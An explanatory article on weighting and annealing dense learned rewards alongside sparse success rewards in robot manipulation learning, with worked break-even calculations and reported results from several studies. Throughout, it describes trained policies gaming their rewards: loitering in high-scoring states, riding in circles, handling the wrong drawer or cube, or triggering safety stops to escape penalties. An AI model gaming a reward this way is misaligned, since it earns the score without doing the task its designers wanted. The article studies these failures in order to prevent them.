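# Weighting and annealing dense learned rewards added to sparse task success in robot learning

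## The two rewards and why they are added together

Reinforcement learning trains a robot by trial and error. A reward function turns the outcome of the robot's actions into a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the robot's behaviour to increase that number. In robot manipulation, where an arm has to open a drawer or press a button, engineers often combine two rewards. One is given for finishing the task. The other is a running score that a trained model computes from camera images and often from a written instruction too. Engineers multiply this score by a weight and add it to the reward for finishing. A badly chosen weight can prevent the robot from learning anything, or teach it to get a high score without finishing the task. Some engineers keep the weight constant, and others reduce it during training, which is called annealing.

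A few terms recur throughout. A policy is the rule that picks the robot's next action from its current state or camera image, nowadays usually a neural network. An episode is one attempt at the task, ending in success or when time runs out. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$$

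Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 received a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37. The algorithm searches for the policy that maximizes expected return alone, so the designer has to express everything they want from the robot through that sum.

The most direct way to reward task completion is a sparse success reward, which gives an amount $B$ (the success bonus, often 1) when the robot completes the task and zero otherwise. This measures what the designer cares about, so as long as the success check works, a policy can get $B$ only by completing the task. But every episode before the first success has a return of zero, so the algorithm cannot tell a near miss from aimless motion.

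How much this hurts depends on the task. *PixL2R* (Goyal, Niekum and Mooney, 2020) trained policies in 39 scenarios from Meta-World, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm handles faucets, windows and coffee machines. Policies were trained for 500,000 steps in each scenario, once with a success reward alone and once with a dense reward handwritten by the benchmark's designers. The dense reward led to significantly more successes in 16 of the 39 scenarios. The others were presumably either easy enough to solve by accident or too hard with either reward. The gap can be much wider in the video game Minecraft. In *MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022), agents with only a success reward milked a cow in 0.0% of test episodes and hunted one in 0.3%, compared with 62.8% and 48.3% for agents with handwritten dense rewards.

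With handwritten dense rewards, someone must write a formula for every task, and the formula usually needs quantities, such as the distance from gripper to handle, that a simulator stores but a camera does not supply. A dense learned reward replaces the formula with a trained model that scores every step, or every few steps, from images. The robot gets feedback from the start of the first episode, but that feedback is an estimate and can be wrong.

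### Kinds of dense learned reward

The simplest kind measures how well the current image matches the instruction. It relies on a vision-language model such as CLIP, which has one network for images and another for text. Both produce vectors in the same space, and training pulls the vectors of matching pictures and captions together. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used the cosine of the angle between the two vectors as the reward:

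$$r_{\text{learned}} = \frac{f(o)\cdot g(l)}{\lVert f(o)\rVert\,\lVert g(l)\rVert}$$

where $f(o)$ is the vector of the camera image, $g(l)$ the vector of the instruction, and the result lies between −1 and 1. The method needs no robot data, and a new task takes only a new sentence. With prompts as short as "a humanoid robot kneeling", a simulated humanoid learned to kneel, do the splits and sit in the lotus position, each with a 100% success rate by a human rater's count. It never learned to cross its arms, and it managed hands on hips only 64% of the time. Rocamonde and colleagues suspected that both poses look too much like ordinary standing for CLIP to separate them. That is a worrying failure for manipulation, where a gripper one centimetre short of a handle looks very much like a gripper on the handle.

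Fan and colleagues refined this idea. Their model, MineCLIP, compares the last 16 frames of video with the instruction and a set of alternatives, and outputs the probability $P$ that the correct instruction fits best. With $N$ instructions in the comparison, the reward is $\max(P - 1/N,\, 0)$, so it is zero when $P$ is no higher than chance.

Instead of an instruction, the engineer can supply a goal image showing the finished task. The reward then rises as the vector of the current image approaches the vector of the goal image, for instance $-\lVert f(o) - f(o_{\text{goal}})\rVert$. This avoids the ambiguities of language, but the distance also depends on features of the image that are unrelated to the task. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MARVL*, plotted the CLIP vectors of images from five Meta-World tasks, each filmed from three viewpoints, and the vectors clustered by camera position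 rather than by task.

Progress models are the more recent kind. Engineers train them on robot videos to estimate, from 0 to 1, how much of the task is done. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) estimates progress for each frame and separately predicts whether the task has succeeded. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) grades a whole episode from 1 to 5, so it becomes a dense reward only if someone queries it repeatedly on the unfinished episode. Lee and colleagues preferred graded progress to a success-or-failure score because it trained better policies in simulation. On three manipulation tasks, policies trained on a learned progress score did nearly as well as policies trained on the simulator's true success signal, while policies trained on a learned success-or-failure score did markedly worse.

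All of these scores contain errors, some noisy and some systematic. In *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning*, Adeniji, Xie and colleagues (2023) traced the scores of three vision-language models along expert demonstrations, where a good score should climb steadily. The curves were so noisy that they used such scores only for pretraining, not as a task reward. Systematic errors are more dangerous because a policy can learn to exploit them. Liang and colleagues report that RoboReward often gave top scores to a robot that had picked up the wrong object. Training reinforced these false positives, which are high scores for behaviour that does not accomplish the task.

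### The weighted sum

The success reward is reliable but silent for most of training, and the learned score is informative but unreliable. Adding them is the obvious compromise:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + w \cdot r_{\text{learned}}$$

where $r_{\text{task}}$ is the sparse success reward and $w$ is the weight. Weighted sums of this sort are older than learned scores. The handwritten reward for milking a cow in MineDojo, for example, paid 10 for each unit of distance gained towards the cow and 200 for the milk. A designer who writes such a formula at least knows what a unit of distance is. A cosine similarity of 0.23 has no comparable meaning, which makes its weight harder to choose.

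In 2022, Fan and colleagues added MineCLIP's score to a binary success reward. *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft* (2023) used the same combination and includes an early example of how it can fail. An agent given the original MineCLIP score and told to hunt a chicken kept looking at the sky, apparently because that view scored well, and its success rate was 0.0%. The success reward was also part of the sum, but it could not correct this behavior because the agent would receive it only after killing a chicken.

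Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FuRL*, brought the sum to robot manipulation in the form now commonly used. They called the weight $\rho$, set it to 0.05, and found that larger values drew the robot away from the task while smaller ones could slow learning. They credit the sum to two works of 2023, but neither trained on a sum, so neither offers advice on choosing $w$. Rocamonde and colleagues replaced the task reward entirely with the similarity score. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, turned their score into a yes-or-no signal with a threshold and used the true reward only for evaluation. When Fu and colleagues ran the similarity-only method on ten Meta-World tasks, it solved none of them, which supports adding the two rewards.

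Only the relative size of the two terms matters, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number and doesn't change how policies rank. A weight of $w = 0.05$ with a success bonus of $B = 1$ therefore ranks policies the same way as $w = 1$ with $B = 20$. A value of $w$ copied from a paper means little without the paper's $B$ and the range of its score.

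### When an extra reward leaves the best policy unchanged

There is a way of adding rewards that cannot change which policy is best, whatever the weight. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the condition. Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state. At every step, add the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one, $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$. This is potential-based shaping. Over an episode of $T$ steps the new return $G'$ works out as follows:

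$$
\begin{aligned}
G' &= \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[r_t + \gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] \\
&= G + \big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \big[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\big] + \dots + \big[\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_{T-1})\big] \\
&= G + \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)
\end{aligned}
$$

Each potential between the start and the end appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. If the potential of the final state is zero by convention, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The robot does not choose where it starts, so this term changes every policy's return by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. However, a progress model does not output zero at the end of an episode, so an implementation that does not overwrite the model's last value with zero leaves in a small reward for ending in a high-scoring state.

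A raw score behaves differently. Adding $w\,\Phi(s_t)$ at each step gives

$$G' = G + w\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\Phi(s_t)$$

and nothing cancels. The extra return depends on every state along the way and, for a positive score, grows with the time the robot spends in states that score well. Loitering, which means staying in such a state without finishing the task, can then earn more than success. According to *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the potential form is also the only safe addition in general: any other can make a worse policy optimal unless one knows more about the environment. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known bugs to rewards outside this form. In one notorious case an agent on a simulated bicycle, paid for progress towards a goal, learned to ride in circles and collect the payment on every lap.

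The weight $w$ therefore has a different effect in each form. Under potential-based shaping, it only rescales the potential, so a poor choice slows learning. With a raw score, it also affects which behaviour has the highest return. Zhou and colleagues describe how, with similarity scores, the robot accumulates small positive rewards for irrelevant movements instead of making progress, because almost any picture of a robot arm bears some resemblance to an instruction about one.

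### Why practitioners add raw scores all the same

Despite the theorem, only a minority of researchers use potentials. Goyal and colleagues turned their learned score into a potential and added it to the sparse reward, and their Meta-World policies learned from fewer attempts. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a case study of a humanoid robot that learns to run, notes that most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics came from direct rewards, which lack the theorem's guarantee, and that experiments with potentials had mostly been limited to grid worlds and other small problems.

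The best direct comparison for a learned score comes from Minecraft. Fan and colleagues tried MineCLIP's output both as a per-step score and as the change in the score from one step to the next, which is the potential form with the discount left out. For finding a portal, a stationary object, the change worked better, because the per-step score led agents to stare at the portal without walking up to it. On four tasks with animals, where the agents also received the success reward, the result went the other way:

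| Task | Per-step score, chance level subtracted | Per-step score, unadjusted | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5% | 8.6% | 7.6% |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1% | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

These are averages over three training runs, and the cow-milking figure in the first column varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 37 points. Still, the gap on hunting a cow is too wide to attribute to luck. In the middle column, failing to subtract the chance level was enough to ruin a per-step score that otherwise worked.

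Noise is a likely reason the change in score performs poorly. If a task takes 200 steps, true progress averages about 0.005 per step. Say a progress model's estimate is typically off by 0.05 in each frame. If the errors in neighbouring frames are independent, the difference between two estimates is off by about 0.07, which is fourteen times the true progress per step. Real errors tend to persist from frame to frame, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. With the same error of 0.05, a raw score of 0.6 is still clearly higher than a score of 0.3.

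The guarantee also limits how much a potential can help. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that, for several standard algorithms, adding a potential-based reward has the same effect as starting the learner with better initial Q-values, its estimates of the return that each action will bring. Experience gradually overwrites these initial values, whereas a raw score keeps influencing the learner at every step while its weight is above zero. This continued influence can guide a robot through a long stretch without successes, but it can also keep the robot from finishing the task once it is able to.

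## Calculating how large the dense term may be

A raw score can keep the robot from finishing if its weight $w$ is too large. The threshold is the $w$ at which a robot that finishes and a robot that loiters get equal returns, so we can find it by writing both returns in terms of $w$ and setting them equal.

### The break-even weight

Suppose an episode lasts at most $T$ steps and ends early if the robot completes the task. A robot that loiters at a score of $h$ the whole time earns $wTh$. A robot that completes the task at step $k$, with a mean score of $m$ until then, earns $wkm + B$. Setting the two equal gives the break-even weight:

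$$wTh = wkm + B \quad\Rightarrow\quad w^* = \frac{B}{Th - km}$$

Above $w^*$, loitering yields a higher return than completing the task, so the better the algorithm maximizes return, the less often the robot finishes. The derivation uses only the definition of the return and is not taken from a paper. The numbers in the examples are invented.

In a 200-step episode, a progress model might give 0.8 per step to a robot that holds a cup just above its saucer until time runs out. A competent robot averages 0.5 per step, then puts the cup down at step 80, which ends the episode and earns a success bonus of 1. The two returns are equal at $w^* = 1/(160 - 40)$, or about 0.0083. At $w = 0.05$, hovering earns 8 and finishing earns 3. Fu and colleagues used 0.05 for their similarity score, but that weight is too large for this progress score, at six times $w^*$.

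The formula treats the loitering robot as if it scored 0.8 from the first step. If both robots instead move identically for 80 steps, and then one finishes while the other waits, the shared part cancels and $w^* = B/(h(T-k)) = 1/96$, or about 0.0104. The break-even weight therefore depends on how many steps are left when the robot could finish. A robot that needs 180 steps gives up only 20 steps of dense reward by finishing, so its break-even weight is 0.0625. Once training cuts this to 80 steps, a weight of 0.05, which was safe before, is almost five times too high.

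Discounting shrinks the bonus and the later scores alike:

$$w^* = \frac{\gamma^k B}{h\,\dfrac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma} - m\,\dfrac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}}$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, the 200 steps of loitering count for 86.6 full steps and the successful robot's 80 steps count for 55.2, while the bonus, discounted to the start of the episode, is worth about 0.45. The break-even weight is then about 0.011, close to the undiscounted answer. Many implementations treat a time-out as an interruption and add an estimate of the reward that would have followed. Loitering then earns $wh/(1-\gamma)$, as if the episode never ended, which lowers the break-even weight to about 0.0085.

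### Episodes that continue after success

When success ends the episode, the robot loses every dense reward it could still have collected. An environment can instead run on to step $T$ and pay the bonus at every later step while the task stays complete. If the progress model gives the completed scene a score of $s$, finishing earns $wkm + w(T-k)s + (T-k)B$, and the break-even weight becomes

$$w^* = \frac{(T-k)B}{Th - km - (T-k)s}$$

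Suppose the saucer with the cup on it scores 0.8, no better than the cup in the air. Then $w^* = 120/24 = 5$, which is 600 times the earlier figure. Even if the arm hides the cup and the completed scene scores only 0.5, $w^*$ is 2. If the completed scene scores 1, the denominator is zero and finishing earns the higher return at every weight. Most of the change comes from giving the bonus 120 times. If the episode continues but the environment gives the bonus only once, the break-even weight for $s = 0.8$ is about 0.042.

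A weight of 0.05 with a bonus of 1 can therefore be a hundredth of the break-even point or six times it, depending on what the environment does after success. Anyone who copies a weight from a paper should also match that behavior.

### Capping the dense total at the size of the bonus

One way to avoid the calculation is to tie the weight to the length of the episode, as Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *DenseReward*, did. They fine-tuned a vision-language-action policy, a large pretrained network that maps images and an instruction to actions, on a simulated benchmark of manipulation tasks called LIBERO. The policy outputs actions in chunks of $C = 5$, and a progress model scores the scene once per chunk. The simulator's success reward has a weight of 1, and the score has a weight of

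$$w = \frac{C}{T_{\max}}$$

where $T_{\max}$ is the maximum length of an episode. An episode contains at most $T_{\max}/C$ scores and none exceeds 1, so the dense total cannot exceed 1 either, which is the size of the bonus. Fang and colleagues explain the choice only by saying that it keeps the accumulated score on a scale comparable to the success reward.

In a 200-step episode this weight is 0.025 per chunk. The robot collects it every fifth step, so it amounts to 0.005 per step, which is below the break-even weight of 0.0083. Weights from different papers are comparable only after one multiplies each by the number of scores in an episode.

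The formula has some consequences that the paper does not work out. Without discounting, a robot that is certain to succeed always earns more by finishing than by loitering, because the bonus alone is worth at least 1 and loitering earns $h$, which is at most 1. Discounting can reverse this in long episodes. With $T_{\max} = 500$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bonus is worth only about 0.01 by step 450, so a robot that finishes then with a mean score of 0.5 has a return of 0.11, while one that loiters at a score of 0.8 has a return of 0.16.

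The cap also does nothing to make the robot finish promptly. In the example with the cup, finishing at step 80 earns 1.20 without discounting. A robot that follows the same path, holds the cup in the air at 0.8 and puts it down at step 190 earns 1.64. To see when such waiting pays, consider a robot that is one action away from success. Finishing now earns $B$, and finishing one step later earns $wh + \gamma B$, so waiting pays if

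$$w > \frac{(1-\gamma)B}{h}$$

Without discounting, the right-hand side is zero, so any positive weight lets the robot increase its return by delaying the last action. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $h = 0.8$, the threshold is 0.0125. The weight of 0.005 is well below that, so delaying does not increase the return for a robot trained with that discount factor.

The discount factor must be close enough to 1 that a late bonus still matters, but not so close that the robot gains by waiting. In the 500-step example, $\gamma = 0.997$ meets both conditions. Finishing at step 450 gives a return of 0.51, compared with 0.41 for loitering, and the weight of 0.002 is below the threshold of about 0.0038 above which waiting is better.

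Risk is harder to deal with, because a real attempt can fail. Say the robot holds the cup above the saucer at step 80, and lowering it might knock everything over, after which the scene scores 0.1 until the end and the robot cannot try again. Holding still earns another $120 \times 0.8/200 = 0.48$. A successful attempt earns 1 and a failed one earns 0.06. The attempt is worth making only if its chance of success $p$ satisfies

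$$p + 0.06(1-p) > 0.48$$

which means $p$ above about 45%. Policies often start below that. The pretrained policy that Liang and colleagues set out to improve succeeded in 20% of its attempts at moving a bowl onto a table. For an attempt with one chance in ten to be worthwhile, the dense total would have to stay below about a quarter of the bonus. The calculation is less gloomy when the robot can recover from a failure, because then it risks a few steps of dense reward rather than all of them.

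### Step costs

A designer can also discourage waiting by charging the robot for every step. In their online training on a real arm, Liang and colleagues did this with the following reward, where $p_t$ is Robometer's progress estimate:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} -1 + p_t & \text{before success} \\ p_t & \text{on the step of success} \end{cases}$$

Each episode ended when Robometer's separate success prediction exceeded 0.6, or after 240 steps. On their own real robot, Fang and colleagues used the same form of reward, given once per action chunk. Neither reward has an explicit bonus. The robot gains 1 by avoiding the penalty on the last step, so in effect both $w$ and $B$ equal 1.

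Because $p_t$ never exceeds 1, no step before success has a positive reward. A robot that holds the cup in the air at 0.8 now loses 0.2 per step, so if it can finish at once, it should. This holds for any $h$ and any discount factor. In general, a cost of $c$ per step raises the break-even weight to

$$w^* = \frac{B + c(T-k)}{Th - km}$$

For the cup, the limit is $121/120$, about 1.01 instead of 0.0083. Robometer's weight of 1 is just under it. The margin is small because the formula again assumes that the robot scores 0.8 from the first step. That is pessimistic for the cup, which the robot must first pick up, but a robot can reach some misleading states quickly. If it can grab the wrong object within a few steps and the model scores the result at 0.9, it loses about 20 in total reward over the episode by holding on to the object, compared with 39 by finishing the task.

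An explicit bonus fixes this. Yin, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *STRUCTRL*, adapted Robometer's reward as a baseline for their own method and added a terminal reward of 2.0:

$$r_k = \begin{cases} \beta(p_k - 1) & \text{before success} \\ \beta p_k + 2.0 & \text{on the first successful chunk} \end{cases}$$

The index $k$ here counts action chunks. Yin and colleagues set the coefficient $\beta$ to 0.070 for a policy with 16-step chunks and 0.044 for one with 10-step chunks, so that the dense rewards would match the scale of the intermediate rewards in their method. They say the negative base stops a failing policy from collecting progress reward by prolonging the episode, and giving no reward after the first success prevents repeated credit for the same achievement. The bonus is 28 or 45 times the coefficient on the score, whereas the two were equal in Robometer's original formula.

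The table applies each scheme to the cup example. The returns are undiscounted and calculated from the published formulas with invented numbers. They are not results from the papers. The last column gives the chance of success above which the gamble at step 80 has a higher expected return than holding still.

| Scheme | Finish at step 80 | Wait at 0.8, finish at step 190 | Loiter at 0.8 | Loiter at 0.9 | Chance needed for a risky attempt |
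|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum, $w = 0.05$, $B = 1$ | 3.0 | 7.4 | 8.0 | 9.0 | No chance is enough |
| Fang and colleagues, in simulation | 1.20 | 1.64 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 45% |
| Liang and colleagues | −39 | −61 | −40 | −20 | 77% |
| Yin and colleagues, chunks of 10 | 1.87 | 1.77 | −0.18 | −0.09 | 15% |

The 77% is perhaps surprising. A step penalty lowers the return for waiting, but it lowers the return for a failed attempt even more, because the robot then receives nearly the full penalty at every remaining step, while success would add only 1. The version with the terminal reward does best here because its reward for success is much larger than anything the score can add or subtract.

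If something other than success can end an episode, such as a safety stop after a collision, a step penalty also gives the robot a reason to trigger it and avoid the remaining penalties. Under Robometer's formula, the total penalty is at most 5 for crashing at step 5, compared with 39 for completing the task. The designer then has to apply the penalty for the steps that the stop cut off or add a separate one of similar size.

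Tasks with several stages need a further adjustment. Liang and colleagues trained a robot to put corn in a pot and then put the lid on, with a new instruction for the second stage. When the instruction changes, the progress estimate falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so with a constant penalty per step, moving on would lower the robot's reward. They therefore subtracted 2 per step in the first stage and 1 in the second, which makes the reward for any step in the second stage at least as high as for any step in the first. They concluded that this always encourages the robot to advance, but advancing can still lower the total reward over an episode, because reaching the second stage restarts the 200-step clock. A robot that stalls at 0.9 in the first stage with 120 steps left adds −132 to its total reward. If it advances and then stays at 0.1 for 200 steps, it adds −180. Whether this matters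 in training depends on how the algorithm treats time-outs.

One gentler way to reward speed is to lower the score of late successes. *Z-1* (2026), a method for fine-tuning vision-language-action policies without a dense reward, does this by multiplying the success score by $\gamma^d$, where $d$ is the number of action chunks before the first success. Failures keep their original score. When every attempt in a group succeeds, the method also switches to a different normalization so that a slow success does not count as a bad example. This is meant to avoid teaching the robot to hurry at the expense of reliability, which a large step cost could do.

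Without a time penalty, a robot may stop moving. The main method of Yin and colleagues rewards each completed subtask once, so a robot that stands still receives no reward and no penalty. They observed policies that collected the rewards for the early subtasks and then stood idle until the time-out. The total of these one-time rewards also needs a limit. A subtask completed at the pace of the human demonstrations earns 0.3, so 14 subtasks add up to 4.2, over twice the terminal reward. Capping the sum in that setting raised the success rate from 44.1% to 47.7%.

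### When the success detector is wrong

In simulation, the success signal usually comes from the simulator and is correct. On a real robot, a model often has to supply it. A false positive then awards the success bonus and also ends the episode, which cancels all remaining step penalties.

Detector quality varies greatly between models and tasks. When Liang and colleagues used RoboReward to detect success on the bowl task, treating its top grade of 5 as success, they counted 6 correct detections and 45 false ones. Robometer made 18 correct detections and no false ones. But Robometer did badly when Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, tested it on a simulated task of opening the middle one of several drawers. It reported success in 73% of the episodes in which the robot opened the middle drawer, and in 89% of those in which the robot opened the upper drawer instead.

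The false detections also came earlier, at step 236 of 300 on average, compared with step 295 for real successes. If predicted progress is 0.6 during those 59 steps, ending early avoids a total per-step penalty of about 24, while the robot gains 1 on the step of success. Luo and colleagues calculated the return of each recorded episode under Robometer's formula and found that a success had a higher return than a wrong-object failure in only 12.5% of random pairs. With Robometer's final success probability as the only reward, the figure was 19.5%, so the per-step penalty and early ending made a poor ranking worse on these episodes.

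They then trained three policies on this return. Success rose by 5.7 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 11.1. Three runs is a small sample, but wrong-object failures rose in all of them, by between 10.5 and 11.7 points. Training on the simulator's own completion signal instead raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error.

Missed successes do less damage than false detections. If the detector fails to register a cup that is already on its saucer and the progress model keeps scoring the scene at 0.95, the robot loses 0.05 for each remaining step, or 6 over 120 steps. It may also knock the cup off. A false detection, however, can make the wrong behaviour the best available policy. This is a reason to set the detection threshold high, although Luo and colleagues found that raising it from 0.6 to 0.7 did not help on the drawer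 task, because the model assigned high confidence to the wrong drawer.

A bonus $B$ that is large relative to $w$ reduces the effect of errors in the progress score but increases the effect of errors in the detector. A terminal reward of 2.0 worked for Yin and colleagues, who used the simulator to check success. If a detector accepts the wrong drawer, a larger bonus would give the robot more reward for opening it.

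### Putting arbitrary scores on a usable scale

The formulas so far assume that the score is a progress estimate between 0 and 1. Many models produce other kinds of scores, such as a similarity, a log-probability or a grade from 1 to 5, which the designer has to convert before using the formulas. Multiplying every score by a constant is harmless because a change in $w$ can undo it, but adding a constant changes how the total reward depends on episode length. Adding 0.2 to every score adds $0.2w$ to the reward at each step, which favors long episodes, and subtracting 0.2 penalizes each step by $0.2w$.

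The effect is largest for similarity scores, which have a big constant part. Suppose the similarity is 0.20 at the start of the episode, averages 0.21 on the way to success and is 0.23 in the loitering pose. With the same episode lengths and bonus as before, $w^*$ is about 0.034. Subtracting the starting value of 0.20 from every score raises $w^*$ to about 0.19, so a weight more than five times as large is safe. The subtraction removes no information about the task. Fan and colleagues similarly subtracted the chance level from MineCLIP's output, which made a large difference in Minecraft.

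RoboReward's lowest grade is 1, so adding the raw grade to the reward at every step rewards the robot even for doing nothing. Luo and colleagues subtracted 1 and divided by 4, which maps the grades onto the range from 0 to 1. The VLAC model compares two frames and estimates the change in progress on a scale from −1 to 1. Rescaling these estimates to the range from 0 to 1 would be a mistake, because "no change" would become 0.5 and the robot would be rewarded for standing still.

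Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Video-Language Critic*, describe a complete procedure for a model whose output can take any value. The model compares a video of the episode so far with an instruction, and its score for the opening frame varies with the starting position of the objects. They processed the score as follows:

1. They subtracted the first score of the episode from all its scores, so that every episode starts at zero.
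2. They divided the result by a running estimate of its spread, using a standard routine from Gymnasium, a software library for reinforcement learning. The routine keeps the variance of an exponential moving average of the rewards at $(1-\gamma)^2$.
3. They gave the dense term a weight of 1 and the success reward a weight of 50, so that success would override the intermediate scores.

The second step fixes the variance of the moving average at $(1-\gamma)^2$. Because the moving average is $(1-\gamma)$ times a discounted sum of past rewards, this gives the discounted sum a standard deviation of 1. If the routine acts on the dense term alone, the accumulated score typically varies by about 1, while success gives a reward of 50. This leaves a wide margin against loitering, whatever the units of the original model.

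Alakuijala and colleagues tried three other pairs of dense and sparse weights: 0.01 and 10, 0.1 and 10, and 0.1 and 20. Across all the pairs they tried, the ratio of dense to sparse weight ranged from 0.001 to 0.02, and they report that every setting performed quite well. This suggests that a designer who has normalized the score and stays well below break-even doesn't need to tune the weight finely. With the success reward alone, a bonus of 50 seemed to work better than 1 or 10 on some tasks. In theory, scaling a lone reward doesn't change which policy is best, but it can affect how quickly a neural network learns.

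Dividing by a running estimate of the spread means that the same camera image can earn different rewards early and late in training, because the spread changes as the robot's behaviour changes. If the robot gets stuck and its scores hardly vary, the routine divides by a small number and enlarges the noise. An alternative is to collect some episodes before training and use them to set lower and upper bounds that stay fixed throughout.

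The bounds must not be computed separately for each episode. TOPReward's score is the log-probability that a vision-language model assigns to the answer "true" when asked whether the robot has completed the task. These scores are then rescaled within each episode to lie between 0 and 1. Liang and colleagues turned off the rescaling when they compared episodes with one another, because otherwise most episodes would end close to 1. A failed attempt would look finished if its last frame scored highest in that episode.

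### Paying for changes in progress

Loitering earns much less if the designer rewards changes in progress instead of levels. If the reward at each step is $w(p_{t+1} - p_t)$, the intermediate terms cancel, as in potential-based shaping, and the episode's total is $w(p_T - p_0)$, regardless of its length. Starting from zero progress, a robot that loiters at 0.8 earns $0.8w$ in total. If the model scores the completed scene 1, finishing earns $w + B$, which is more at any weight. If the model underrates the completed scene at 0.5, the break-even weight is $B/0.3$, about 3.3, which is 400 times the break-even weight when levels are rewarded.

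Leaving out the discount factor has a small effect when the algorithm discounts rewards, as one can see by splitting the change in two:

$$p_{t+1} - p_t = (\gamma p_{t+1} - p_t) + (1-\gamma)\,p_{t+1}$$

The first part is the potential-based form. The second is a raw score with its weight multiplied by $1-\gamma$, so some incentive to loiter remains. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this incentive is a hundred times weaker than with the raw score at full weight.

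The dense term must also subtract reward when progress falls. Setting negative changes to zero to avoid discouraging exploration lets the robot collect reward repeatedly by undoing and redoing its work. Suppose it lifts the cup and puts it back every 20 steps, and the score swings between 0.3 and 0.8. Over 200 steps it collects ten gains of 0.5, or $5w$, while completing the task earns $w + B$. With a bonus $B$ of 1, repeating the lift earns more than completing the task at any weight $w$ above 0.25.

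One compromise is to reward progress only once, at the end of the episode, which avoids the noise of step-by-step changes. *Tev* (2026) does this for software agents, with a return of 1 for passing the task plus $\lambda$ times the final progress. A run that passes receives $1 + \lambda$ and one that fails receives at most $\lambda$, so partial progress can never outrank success. Strict potential-based shaping would set the final potential to zero, but then all failed runs from the same start would receive the same return. Tev's training algorithm learns by comparing several attempts at one task, so it learns nothing when they all fail with equal returns. *Tev* describes a case in which all 192 attempts, in 24 groups, had a success reward of zero.

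*Tev* states the guarantee only for deterministic policies, a restriction that matters when an attempt to finish the task can fail. With $\lambda = 1$, stopping at a progress of 0.8 earns 0.8, while attempting to finish earns 2 if it succeeds and 0.1 if it fails and leaves progress at 0.1. The attempt has a higher expected reward only if its chance of success is above 37%. With $\lambda = 0.2$, this threshold falls to 12%.

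## Testing what a learned reward will amplify before training on it

A weight below the break-even value gives the robot more total reward for finishing than for loitering, but the robot can still learn to perform the right action on the wrong object. This mistake can get a high learned reward without any loitering, and training can make it more common even while the success rate rises. Luo and colleagues, whose drawer task was discussed above, measured this effect and found a way to predict it from the policy's behaviour before training.

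### Success and wrong-object failures can rise together

In the simulated drawer task, a robot arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer starts partly open. An episode counts as a wrong-object failure if the robot fails the task and pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further open. The robot runs a diffusion policy, a neural network that turns random noise into a short sequence of actions over several refinement steps. After training on demonstrations, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of episodes and had wrong-object failures in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues then fine-tuned it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for 5,040 episodes per run.

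The policy received one reward per episode. In some runs this was Robometer's predicted probability of success at the end of the video, and in others it was RoboReward-8B's grade, rescaled to between 0 and 1. Control runs used the true completion reward, which is how far open the middle drawer was at the end of the episode, as measured in the simulator. Luo and colleagues tested all the resulting policies on the same 512 random seeds. The table gives changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

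| Reward | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 ± 3.4 | +10.9 ± 3.6 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 ± 4.7 | +11.6 ± 3.8 |
| True completion | 5 | +13.9 ± 4.4 | +1.6 ± 3.6 |

Wrong-object failures rose in every Robometer run, by 9.2 to 13.5 points. Three more runs with Robometer and three more with true completion gave a similar result. The starting policy, task and algorithm were the same throughout, so the reward caused the difference between the Robometer and true-completion runs.

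Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different drawer layout and a starting policy already partly trained on learned rewards. Robometer raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8. Comparing the same seeds before and after training shows that most of the new wrong-object failures came from executions that had previously failed in some other way. Across five runs, 189 of those executions became wrong-object failures and 302 became successes. Changes between success and wrong-object failure nearly cancelled out, with 45 executions going one way and 50 the other.

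The effect also appeared on a real Franka arm, using the policies from the first experiment without further training. Over 120 trials per condition, wrong-object failures occurred in 8.3% of trials with the starting policy, 10.0% with the policies trained on true completion, and 24.2% with the policies trained on Robometer. The success rates were 10.8%, 20.0% and 17.5%, respectively.

In a second simulated task, the robot has to place a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The result depended on where the cubes stood. In one placement, with a decoy of nearly the same red, training on Robometer raised wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69%. When the two cubes swapped places, training on the same reward eliminated wrong-object stacks and raised success above 80%.

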